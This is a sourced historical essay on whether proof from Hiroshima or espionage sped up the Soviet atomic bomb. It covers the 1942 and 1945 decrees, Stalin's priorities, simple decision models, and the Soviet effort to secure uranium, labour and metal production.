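# What sped up the Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima: the proof that it worked, or espionage

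## How an atomic bomb is made, and where the Soviet project stood in mid-1945

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one. The Americans had taken six and a half years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission to a bomb, according to *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001). Colonel Raymond Franck writes in his foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) that Washington had assumed its monopoly would last about a decade.

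There are two competing explanations for why the Soviet project sped up after Hiroshima. According to the first, the decisive factor was the Demonstration, the public proof in August 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built and would work. Stalin could then commit a ruined country to the project without wondering whether the money would be wasted. According to the second, the decisive factor was espionage, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb as a member of the British mission, and several other agents passed Moscow a large part of what the Americans had learned. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, falls somewhere between public proof and espionage, since anyone could buy it and it had real technical content. The Soviet Union was a Follower, a country or company trying to reproduce what another has already achieved. How much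 a Follower gains from proof or from secrets depends on what it still has to do.

### Fission, fissile material and two kinds of bomb

Fission occurs when a neutron strikes a heavy atomic nucleus and splits it, releasing some of the energy inside. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered it in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once. The splitting nucleus also releases more neutrons. If more than one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the number of splittings grows exponentially. This chain reaction can cause an explosion, or it can be held steady to produce heat. The idea came easily once news of fission was out. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counts three physicists who reached it independently within about a week.

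Ordinary uranium will not explode because nearly all of it is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is the lighter isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are forms of the same element that differ in mass). A bomb needs a much higher share of uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment, or isotope separation. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment has to use their small difference in mass. It took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

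The plutonium route avoids the need to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. In a nuclear reactor, a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. The reactor needs a moderator, a substance such as very pure graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause further fission. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the fissile materials, meaning they can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

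The Americans funded two bomb designs during the war. A gun-type bomb drives two pieces of enriched uranium together, while an implosion bomb compresses plutonium with explosives. The gun was comparatively easy to design, and implosion was very hard. But the gun acts too slowly for plutonium, so a country that uses plutonium to avoid enriching uranium has to develop the harder implosion design.

Ord has diagrammed the prerequisites for an atomic bomb. A bomb requires the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment and the development of the bomb itself. The bomb can use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and both routes require natural uranium. The uranium-235 route also requires a gun-type design and any one of several methods of separating isotopes. The plutonium route also requires an efficient reactor layout, either of two kinds of moderator, a working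 reactor, a chemical separation process and an implosion design. A project that lacks any one of the requirements for its chosen route cannot build a bomb, however far along it is with the rest.

Political commitment belongs on the list with the technical achievements because fissile material has to be made in factories, and only a government committed to the project will build them. Scientists can work out the concepts, and a good deal of the design, with a few rooms and a blackboard. According to Ord, the American programme spent about 15 million dollars in its first three years, under a badly run committee, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. At its peak in June 1944 it employed some 125,000 people.

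Ord notes that the diagram leaves out the order of events. For example, every country that tried to build a bomb began designing reactors before it had the idea of a plutonium bomb. The diagram also gives no durations, so it shows what a Follower must have but not which item will delay it.

The rival explanations apply to different parts of the work. Proof that a bomb works first affects political commitment, and only through that the things money can buy. Stolen papers help with the parts that consist of knowledge, namely the idea of plutonium, the reactor layout and the implosion design. Neither changes how much uranium a country has in the ground.

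### Soviet physics before the German invasion

Soviet physicists had the basic concepts about as early as anyone. Abram Ioffe's Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute opened a department of nuclear physics in December 1932, and within a year Igor Kurchatov, who later led the bomb project, was its head. The Radium Institute, also in Leningrad, had the first cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) in Europe. Paul Dirac and Frédéric Joliot attended the first Soviet conference on the atomic nucleus in 1933.

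Russian accounts differ on how good this community was. In *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025), Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, writing from the institute that Kurchatov founded, rank the community's pre-war work with that of the best laboratories in the world. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, says that even if Soviet physicists were not in the front rank, they were very close to it. I think the reactor work described below supports this more modest judgement.

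In 1939 and 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, of the Institute of Chemical Physics in Leningrad, published a series of papers on the conditions under which uranium would sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 two of Kurchatov's students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause.

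Zeldovich and Khariton's most important work here was an unpublished estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material in which an explosive chain reaction will run. Their figure was in kilograms, whereas a French estimate of 1939 had been in tons, which would have put a bomb beyond any country's means. David Holloway, the Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that they started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch built on that paper in the secret 1940 memorandum that led Britain to start work on a bomb. Ord adds that only the Soviet and British teams definitely worked out for themselves that a bomb must run on fast neutrons, ones that no moderator has slowed. The American programme missed this for two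 years.

So scientists in Leningrad had the central insight without the help of spies, but their government was not interested in it. The British memorandum led to an official committee within months, while the Soviet estimate was still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941.

Soviet scientists had tried to interest the state. In July 1940 three senior academicians wrote to the government asking for work on isotope separation, a powerful cyclotron and a state reserve of uranium, and the Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission that month. Three physicists in Kharkov sent the defence commissariat a claim for a uranium bomb, though Khariton later judged that their design had nothing to do with a real one. Nikolai Semyonov, who directed Khariton's institute, sent his own plea for a bomb to the oil industry commissariat. Officials largely ignored both bomb proposals, and according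 to Shamberg most physicists would not have blamed them, since they generally thought any practical use was fifteen or twenty years away.

Some veterans remembered it differently. A. M. Petrosyants, who worked on the project, claimed in 1995 that without the invasion the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Petrzhak, whom Kovalchuk and colleagues quote, thought a chain reaction before 1942 was possible. Shamberg attributes Petrosyants's claim to patriotic feeling, since the country had almost no uranium of its own and no industry to process it. The reactor work gives further reason for doubt, because a chain reaction before 1942 would have required Soviet physicists to find their own mistake quickly. They had considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they found, correctly, that such a reactor needs enriched uranium. American researchers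 had seen in 1939 that an uneven arrangement is more efficient, and it turned out to work with natural uranium. Soviet physicists took it up only in 1943, after intelligence reports had prompted them to look again.

### From the 1942 decree to July 1945

The invasion stopped nearly all of this. The leading institutes moved east, to Kazan and other cities, and Kurchatov spent the late summer and autumn of 1941 on the Black Sea, demagnetising warships to protect them from mines. The subject revived mostly because agents reported on British, American and German work. Flerov had also noticed that Western journals no longer printed anything on fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

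On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed a directive that Ioffe had drafted. Its text is available as the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), a misleading archive title, because the committee was the Soviet war cabinet. The directive ordered a feasibility study, although histories often treat it as the start of the Soviet bomb, which in a sense it was. The Academy of Sciences was to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. To do this, it was to open a special laboratory, try two methods of enrichment on a laboratory scale and produce enough uranium-235 for physical measurements. The text does not mention a production plant or plutonium.

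A few weeks later an official told Kurchatov that the government had decided on a "broad" expansion of uranium work, according to a history from the Russian weapons institute VNIITF. The expansion came slowly. A second decree, of 11 February 1943, placed the laboratory in Moscow and gave political supervision of it to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Ioffe, at 63, declined to lead it and recommended Kurchatov, who was 40 and far from sure that this was the right work to do in the middle of a war. The laboratory took the name Laboratory No. 2 and dates its founding to 12 April 1943. Scientific Russia reports that in August Ioffe signed the order transferring the laboratory's first ten people from Kazan.

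The laboratory's staff worked in borrowed rooms for a year. At the end of April 1944, when the laboratory had just moved into its own building, it had 74 employees by Shamberg's count: 25 scientists, 6 engineers and technicians, 12 workers and 31 support staff. Kovalchuk and colleagues give 100 for 1944 as a whole. Comparing either figure with the Manhattan Project's 125,000 is not quite fair, because most of the American effort went into building plants, a stage the Soviet project had not yet reached.

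Sources disagree about when Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, took over the project from Molotov. Shamberg dates this to August 1945, when Stalin made Beria chairman of the new Special Committee. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the project passed to Beria at the end of 1944 and moved faster from then on. The earlier date looks right, since by May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were the ones writing to Stalin for more staff.

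They asked for about 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory over the following year. That request is the best single measure of the project just before Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet effort in early 1945 involved roughly a thousand people, perhaps fewer, about as many as the failed German project.

This is some evidence, though not proof, that intelligence alone could not move Stalin. Beria and Kurchatov had been reading stolen British and American papers for years, and they asked for 400 people. But Germany had surrendered only that month, and the end of the war might have released men and money for the project even if no bomb had fallen on Japan.

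Measured against Ord's list, the Soviet project was uneven in July 1945. It had the basic concepts, a small group of first-rate physicists, a sensible research programme and a growing body of intelligence from its agents on the American plutonium bomb. It had no assured supply of uranium, no reactor, no plutonium and no factory for making any of these. Its political backing was modest, enough for a laboratory. According to Physics Today, it became a high-priority industrial effort in the weeks after Hiroshima.

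### What it means to say that something saved time

The claim that espionage or the Demonstration sped up the Soviet bomb is counterfactual, since it implies that the bomb would have taken longer without that factor. Nobody can test this directly, so the claim is only as reliable as the account of the project behind it. The most important part of that account is the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. Saving time on any other task does not bring that date forward.

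Suppose, for illustration, that work on the fissile material and work on the design start together. The material takes four years, and the design takes five years without stolen papers or three with them. The bomb needs both, so it is ready after five years without the papers and after four with them. The papers shorten the design work by two years but the whole project by only one. If uranium were scarce and the material took six years, the papers would save no time, whereas if the material took three years, they would save two. In general, the finishing date is *s* + max(*m*, *d*), where *s* is the date full-scale work begins, and *m* and *d* are the times needed for the material and the design.

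The Demonstration would mainly shorten *s*, by getting serious work started, and *m*, by bringing in miners and builders. But as the example shows, a stolen design saves more time when *m* is shorter. Part of the saving therefore depends on both the Demonstration and espionage, and there is no neutral way to divide it between them, so separate estimates of the years each one saved need not add up to the total.

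If the United States had not bombed Hiroshima, Stalin would still have had agents who had told him to expect an American test in July 1945. They would probably have reported its success, giving him a private version of the proof. Without espionage, he would have had the proof from Hiroshima but not the papers his spies supplied. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could still have gone ahead, though more slowly. How much more slowly depends on whether they would have been waiting for a design or for plutonium.

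## What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

Stalin already had secret reports on the American project when the Soviet state began full-scale work on a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The timing suggests that the explosion prompted the decision, in which case it added something the reports lacked, but the end of the war might have led to much the same decision anyway.

### A report in July and a remark at Potsdam

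On 10 July 1945 Vsevolod Merkulov, the commissar for state security, wrote to Beria that the United States had scheduled its first atomic test for that month (*Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security to L.P. Beria*, 1945, National Security Archive). Merkulov cited several reliable agents and expected an explosion that same day with a force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place six days later, and the bomb was three or four times as powerful as he had predicted.

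Nobody has shown that Stalin saw this letter. Its Russian editors think it quite possible that Beria had passed him the information by the time Stalin left Moscow on 16 July for the Potsdam conference of the three Allied leaders. Their evidence is indirect, since it rests on the original being missing from Beria's archive, which would make sense if it had gone to Stalin. When they wrote, nobody had searched Stalin's own papers for it.

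On 24 July, after the day's session, President Truman told Stalin about the weapon. No official record of the exchange has been found, so historians depend on memoirs, which the U.S. Department of State's *Editor's Note* collects. Truman remembered casually mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". His Secretary of State, James Byrnes, who heard about the exchange from Truman minutes later, remembered that Truman had described a bomb far more destructive than any other and said the Americans would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman does not call the weapon atomic in any of these accounts.

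The witnesses also disagree about how Stalin took the news. Truman noticed no special interest. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote that Truman thought Stalin had no idea what he was hearing about. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted. When Churchill asked Truman how it had gone, Truman said Stalin had not asked a single question.

Byrnes explained the vagueness to the historian Herbert Feis in 1958, according to the editors' notes in the National Security Archive. He said he had wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the war with Japan, and feared that Stalin would hurry into it if he understood what the bomb could do. So he and Truman settled on a passing mention, which took less than a minute.

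In the Soviet version, Stalin understood perfectly well and acted at once. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) has him telling his advisers in private that the Americans wanted to "raise the price" and that Kurchatov must hurry, but it cites no witness. A reviewer of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, had heard a similar story from a Russian historian who was a very junior official at Potsdam. The historian claimed to have overheard Stalin sending an order to speed up the bomb. The reviewer gave the story little weight because the historian's own book contained many serious errors.

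If the story were true, Truman's private remark, on top of the agents' reports, would have been enough to start the rush, and the destruction of Hiroshima would have added little. The museum says that the regime stepped up its programme immediately after Potsdam, with an engineering council under General Boris Vannikov. But Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov's *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* places the project's technical and engineering councils within the Special Committee, which did not exist until 20 August. None of these accounts mentions a decree from the thirteen days between Truman's remark and Hiroshima. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, since the conference ran until 2 August and Stalin had at most four days in Moscow before the bomb fell.

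### The decree of 20 August

Stalin signed decree GKO-9887 as chairman of the State Defense Committee, the war cabinet. The decree's thirteen clauses (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945) set up the organisation that built the bomb.

Clause 1 of the decree created the Special Committee, chaired by Beria, with eight other members. Only two of the nine were there as scientists: Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had worked for about twelve years in Cambridge and was well known in the West. Most of the others had experience running the economy. Nikolai Voznesensky headed Gosplan, the state planning agency. Vannikov had been commissar of munitions until Stalin released him to run the First Main Directorate, the new agency that would manage the project's institutes, mines and plants. Molotov, who had once supervised the uranium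 work, received a full copy of the decree but was not made a member. The membership alone suggests that Stalin now had factories in mind, since a laboratory would have little need for the head of national planning.

Clause 2 gave the committee authority over everything from research and geological surveys to "the development and production of an atomic bomb". It also covered uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. Stalin claimed foreign ore from the start because the Soviet Union had no assured supply of its own.

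The clauses on money took the project out of the ordinary budget process. The Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and Gosplan then entered the amounts under the heading "Special Expenditures of the GKO". The committee had its own account at the State Bank, and the Directorate's institutes and plants no longer had to register their staff with the financial authorities. According to Goncharov and colleagues, in 1946 the government also allowed the new weapons design bureau, KB-11, to put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates and to pay whatever the work cost.

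In clause 11 Stalin forbade any organisation or individual to interfere in the Directorate's work, or even ask for information about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee. Since he chaired that committee, this meant that practically nobody but Stalin could question Beria. The rule kept rival ministries away from the project's supplies, but it also left hardly anyone able to object if money was being wasted. A government takes that risk more readily when it knows that a bomb can be built.

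In clause 13, Stalin told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to obtain fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and put him in charge of every intelligence agency's work on the subject. If anything, proof that a bomb works makes secrets about it more valuable, because a government that has decided to build one has a use for every detail. In November 1945 a Soviet physicist, Yakov Terletsky, went to Copenhagen with a list of questions for Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist to have advised the American project, and Beria sent Stalin a report of the answers. Holloway, in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994), finds that Bohr gave away nothing that the Americans had not already published in the Smyth Report.

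The scientific plan hardly changed. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that in April 1945, four months before the decree, Kurchatov had reported to Beria on four lines of work: a graphite reactor, a uranium enrichment plant, heavy water for a second type of reactor, and the design of the bomb. That spring his laboratory had also begun to develop an industrial reactor. In August Kurchatov gained the authority and money to carry out the plan.

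The State Defense Committee ceased to exist in September 1945, but the Special Committee continued as what Goncharov and colleagues call an independent body directly under Stalin. It met more than 140 times before the party leadership abolished it in June 1953, at the meeting where Beria's colleagues had him arrested.

### Stalin's meeting with Kurchatov

On the evening of 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov for about an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. The best record of what Stalin wanted from the project is *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov … and Stalin* (Kurchatov, 1946), which Kurchatov wrote for himself. The notes give his impressions of the meeting, and the published text omits several passages.

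Stalin told Kurchatov that small-scale work was not worth the time and that he should work broadly, "on a Russian scale", with the utmost help. He wanted Kurchatov to work quickly and crudely rather than look for cheap methods or polish the result. All great inventions, he said, including the steam locomotive, had started out crude.

Some histories have Stalin saying nearly the opposite about speed. In an older translation, published as Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Stalin says it was "not necessary" to work quickly and in crude forms. That version also lacks the sentence about the locomotive. The later translation is almost certainly right, because the locomotive is an argument for accepting crude work and Stalin then asked for a written list of whatever would speed up the work.

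He also said that Soviet scientists were so modest they did not notice how badly they lived, and that even a state that had suffered so much could arrange for several thousand people to live very well, with country houses and cars. He wanted to make the fullest use of German specialists, equipment and factories. In the same conversation, someone raised doubts about the loyalty of four leading physicists, including Ioffe and Kapitsa. Kapitsa had been complaining that Beria did not understand science, and by the middle of 1946 he was out of the project.

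Editors at the Cold War International History Project note that only a month earlier the Soviet government had agreed to an American request for a United Nations commission on the international control of atomic energy. They infer that Stalin expected little from the talks. He seems to have been determined to get a bomb whatever the diplomats agreed.

Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One". The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people, and its European part was in ruins. Any account of Hiroshima's effect has to explain why its government spent so freely on a weapon it had kept at laboratory scale three months before the decree.

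### What the explosion added to the secret reports

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets of the war was a single bit of information, that atomic weapons were feasible. It mattered because governments didn't know the order of magnitude of the resources a bomb would take, or whether the work would last years or decades. Ord compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. A government that stopped before it had a bomb would lose the money it had spent.

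In a simple model, a state tries to build a bomb if *p* × *V* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of a bomb to the state and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* = 3*C*. If *p* is 0.3, the expected return is 0.9*C*, which is less than the cost, so the state does not try. Once another country explodes a bomb, *p* is near 1 and the expected return is nearly 3*C*, so the state goes ahead, even though its wealth, its scientists and its desire for a bomb have not changed.

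By the same inequality, proof changes the decision only for a state that values the bomb at more than its cost, but not by enough to go ahead without proof. A state that values it at ten times its cost would have gone ahead at *p* = 0.3, and one that values it at less than its cost will refuse even when success is certain. The Soviet Union before August 1945, with a laboratory but no plants, behaved like a state that proof could sway. But a country fighting for its life might also have built no plants because it could not spare *C* at any odds.

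An American bomb did not prove that the Soviet Union could build one. For a Follower, *p* is the chance that a bomb is possible at all multiplied by the chance that this particular country can make it. Hiroshima raised the first chance to 1 and left the second roughly where it was. The second may have been well below 1 because the Soviet Union had so little uranium in hand, but on the illustrative numbers it only had to be better than one in three.

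Ord cites two occasions when knowing that a bomb was feasible led the Soviet Union to scale up, one in 1942 and the other right after Hiroshima. The first is a poor example, because in September 1942 nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction and Soviet agents could report only that other countries were trying. Stalin responded with a feasibility study. The contrast with August 1945 helps Ord's case, because the Soviet Union set up only a small laboratory in response to news that others thought a bomb possible, but created the Special Committee after Hiroshima.

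Hiroshima also gave the Soviet leaders a better idea of the bomb's power. Merkulov's figure of 5,000 tons had been far too low, and a number in a secret letter had less effect than a destroyed city. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's research, Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but felt no urgency, because they had not understood what the weapon would mean in international politics. It is hard to say how much the force of the explosion impressed Stalin. He claimed after 1945 that the bomb could not decide a war, but he had good reason to say so while only the United States had one.

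The third change was political. The United States now had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, just as the two were settling the future of Europe and East Asia. In the inequality, the bomb's power and the American monopoly both raise *V*, while proof raises *p*. A higher *V* alone could have been enough to make the state commit. If *p* stays at 0.3 and the bomb's value rises from 3*C* to 4*C*, the expected return rises from 0.9*C* to 1.2*C*, and the state commits without proof.

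### Was it the proof or the monopoly?

Holloway thinks the monopoly mattered most. Carnegie Quarterly quotes his view that the danger for Stalin "was not the atomic bomb as such, but the American monopoly of the bomb". Stalin feared atomic diplomacy, in which Washington would use the threat of the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. He did not expect war soon. He had begun to demobilise in early summer 1945 and continued through 1947, and he knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had (nine in 1946, by Carnegie Quarterly's count).

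Kovalchuk and colleagues describe a more immediate fear, writing that it was obvious to the Soviet leaders that their country would most likely be the next target. They cite no document for this, and the Soviet government was sending soldiers home, which a government expecting an atomic attack would not usually do. Holloway's version fits Stalin's conduct better, though part of it rests on what Stalin reportedly told the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, and Holloway warns that Gromyko's memoirs need cautious handling.

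The August 1945 decree setting up the Special Committee does not settle whether proof that the bomb worked or espionage sped up the Soviet project. Stalin gave no reason in it for creating the committee and mentioned neither Hiroshima nor the United States. However, he no longer asked whether a uranium bomb was possible, as he had in his directive of September 1942. The proof from Hiroshima would explain this change, but so might Kurchatov's years of reading intelligence.

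On 29 September 1944, after a month studying some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that foreign countries had gathered scientific and engineering forces on a scale unprecedented in the history of science, and that the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory". Anyone who believed him could have foreseen an American monopoly, but the response was modest. On 3 December the State Defense Committee formally gave Beria responsibility for the uranium work and set aside land in Moscow for Kurchatov's laboratory. The following May, the two men made their request for about 400 more people.

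So the mere prospect of a monopoly did not move Stalin, partly because of the war with Germany and partly because of disbelief. One Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria had suspected the reports were a trap, meant to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. A working bomb removed that worry. The proof and the monopoly are therefore less independent as explanations than they look. A monopoly of a weapon that may not work is not very frightening, so the proof had to come first, or at least at the same time.

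According to Kurchatov's notes of January 1946, Stalin told him not to look for cheap ways to build the bomb. Proof that the bomb worked does not by itself explain this instruction, because certainty that a project will succeed is a reason to start it, but not to hurry or overpay. Suppose that a slow programme costs *C*, a crash programme costs 2*C* and the bomb is worth 3*C* whenever it arrives. Once success is certain, both programmes are worth paying for, but the slow one leaves a surplus of 2*C* and the crash one only *C*, so a state that cared only about getting a bomb eventually would choose the slow one. Stalin must therefore have thought that having the bomb sooner was worth a great deal. The American monopoly is the most natural explanation, though the published passages of the notes do not mention the United States.

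Most plausibly, proof that the bomb worked made Stalin willing to pay for factories, and the American monopoly made him willing to pay extra for speed. Both came from the same explosion. Had the Americans kept their success secret, he would have had to learn of it mainly through agents whose reports Beria had long distrusted. Such reports might have persuaded him within months, especially with the war over. But under the request Beria and Kurchatov made in May 1945 for the following year, the project would still have been essentially a laboratory in the spring of 1946.

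## People, uranium and reactors: what set the date of the first test

On 2 April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines had 565 workers, including those still building them. The mines had no roads or housing, and according to Shamberg, donkeys and the occasional camel carried the ore out of the Pamir mountains. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the bomb project in some capacity, according to official figures Holloway cited to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Stalin's decree of August 1945 made this growth possible. The work done in the four years before the first test shows which tasks delayed it.

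### Miners, builders and prisoners

Half of the 600,000 people prospected for uranium or mined it. About 200,000 mined it in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected or mined inside the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 or so worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment and plutonium plants, and the rest of the project.

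The Soviet total is nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,000, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The Soviet figures are from 1951, two years after the first test, when the project was building more reactors. The American count also presumably leaves out the miners in the Belgian Congo who dug ore for the Manhattan Project. Without its miners and prospectors, the Soviet project employed about 300,000 people.

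Figures from before the test are patchier. In 1947 and 1948 about 45,000 people were building the plutonium site in the southern Urals, known as Combine No. 817, and Shamberg says most of them were prisoners. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on the enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk. Workers there slept in wooden barracks, about 150 men in each, and at first did everything by hand, because most of the construction machinery arrived only in 1948 and 1949. A prisoner who beat his daily quota by enough had that day counted as three days of his sentence.

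The Soviet prison-camp system was responsible for uranium before the bomb became urgent. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) traces the connection to 1940, when the first need was to find and mine more ore. The job went to the branch of the NKVD, the security and police ministry, that ran camps for mining and metallurgy. In December 1944 the State Defense Committee put the NKVD in charge of all uranium mining and processing, under Beria's deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin. The first director of the NKVD's new uranium institute came from the Norilsk nickel combine, notorious for the number of convicts who had died building it. The project therefore already relied on forced labour before Hiroshima, which led to far more of it.

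The scientists lived very differently. Goncharov and colleagues describe high wages, reserved housing and regular flights to Moscow at KB-11, the weapons design bureau. Its staff also had larger food rations while the whole country was still on ration cards.

Spending is harder to total than labour because the project was outside the ordinary budget process. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt's CIA history of the search for the Soviet programme, gives two small sums. A scientist who defected said that in 1947 there was a prize of 100,000 roubles for anyone who could make a membrane good enough for enriching uranium. A group of Soviet buyers in the United States spent some three million dollars in the late 1940s on goods apparently for the project. Neither sum helps much in estimating the total, so the number of workers is a better guide to how much of the country's resources the programme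 used.

### Where the uranium came from

Colonel B. N. Chirkov, the first director of Combine No. 6, a mining enterprise in Central Asia, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin spoke to him around the time of his appointment. Stalin told him that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to take ten or fifteen years to build a bomb, and that the Americans would need about five years to build enough bombs to dictate terms. Kurchatov had assured the Politburo that he could have a bomb within that time if he had uranium. Shamberg is struck by the accuracy of Stalin's forecast, but Chirkov may have remembered it as more accurate than it was. The condition about uranium is easier to believe, because in May 1945 Kurchatov had seven tons of uranium oxide, by Oleynikov's account, and he wanted about 50 tons of pure metal for an experimental reactor alone.

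General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to preserve this shortage. He believed the world had few uranium deposits, and in December 1945 he claimed the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany already assigned to the Soviet zone. Groves also had American aircraft bomb the Auer company's plant north of Berlin, which made uranium metal for the German project.

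Groves made one exception in 1943, when American officials refused a Soviet order for uranium under the wartime aid programme and he had it approved. He thought a refusal would hint at how much the Americans cared about uranium, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union received ten kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of uranium compounds, too little to matter.

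In May 1945 a Soviet team of physicists and NKVD officers went to Germany to look for scientists, equipment and uranium. Oleynikov recounts how Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, who later led the work on enrichment, made their own search for ore. A bookkeeper at a Berlin factory pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records mentioned a company that had shipped several hundred tons of it. The physicists had military counterintelligence arrest one of the company's managers, who at first refused to say where the uranium was but, after a night of questioning, named a town called Neustadt. There were about ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone, and the physicists tried nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe. They found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide there, next to barrels of lead in a tannery warehouse.

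Another Soviet group found nearly 100 tons at the Auer plant itself, despite the bombing. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. Oleynikov thinks this agrees with the two finds, but the amounts he describes add up to little more than 200 tons. Shamberg mentions only about 100 tons. Kurchatov's figure is probably the best, since he wrote soon after the event and his laboratory was waiting for the material.

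Even 300 tons was less than a third of the 1,000 tons the Americans had removed, but it was enough for the experimental reactor and the first load of the production reactor. Oleynikov puts these at 46 and 150 tons of uranium, or 196 in total. Uranium oxide is roughly 85 per cent uranium by weight, so 300 tons would yield about 250 tons of metal before losses. The 1,000 tons might have fed later Soviet reactors, but losing it probably did not delay the first bomb.

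Groves was also wrong about geology. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the border between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Until then the best-known mine in the area was at Jáchymov on the Czech side, and British intelligence learned that in 1946 it was sending one ten-ton wagon of ore to the Soviet Union every ten days. Supply grew quickly, according to the yearly figures Shamberg takes from Russian official histories.

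| Year | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tons) | Uranium from Central Asia (tons) | Eastern European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 | not given | not given |
| 1947 | 209 | 66 | 76% |
| 1948 | 447 | 136 | 77% |
| 1949 | 979 | 200 | 83% |
| 1950 | 1,623 | 258 | 86% |

The Eastern European column covers East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Central Asian ore was so poor that in 1947 Combine No. 6 processed nearly 2,700 tons of rock for every ton of uranium, which helps explain why mining took so many people.

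Soviet teams found the German uranium oxide in May and June 1945, before Hiroshima, because the Red Army had occupied eastern Germany. Neither espionage nor the proof that the bomb worked explains this find. The occupation also gave the Soviet Union the Saxon uranium mines, although it took a crash programme to fill them with workers. Victory over Germany was therefore a third reason the Soviet Union built the bomb so quickly, and it may have been the most important one for the uranium supply.

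### Nikolaus Riehl and the metal

Reactors need very pure uranium metal. A Soviet institute had produced its first ingot, of a little over a kilogram, in late 1944, and the project now had to make tens of tons. Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer company's chief scientist, did the most to make this possible. He was born in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. Near the end of the war he had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that the British or the Americans would reach it first. In mid-May 1945 two of Kurchatov's physicists, dressed as NKVD colonels in borrowed uniforms, found him there. They asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, but by his own later account he was away for ten years.

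The NKVD flew Riehl to Moscow in June with his family and some of his staff. He set up production in a former munitions plant at Elektrostal, east of the capital, with equipment that Soviet teams had stripped from Auer and other German companies. When a large vacuum oven failed to arrive, Zavenyagin discovered that it had gone to Siberia by mistake and sent a cargo plane for it. On a visit to Riehl's first small laboratory, he asked the Soviet workmen where each piece of equipment had come from, and they told him that all of it came from Germany.

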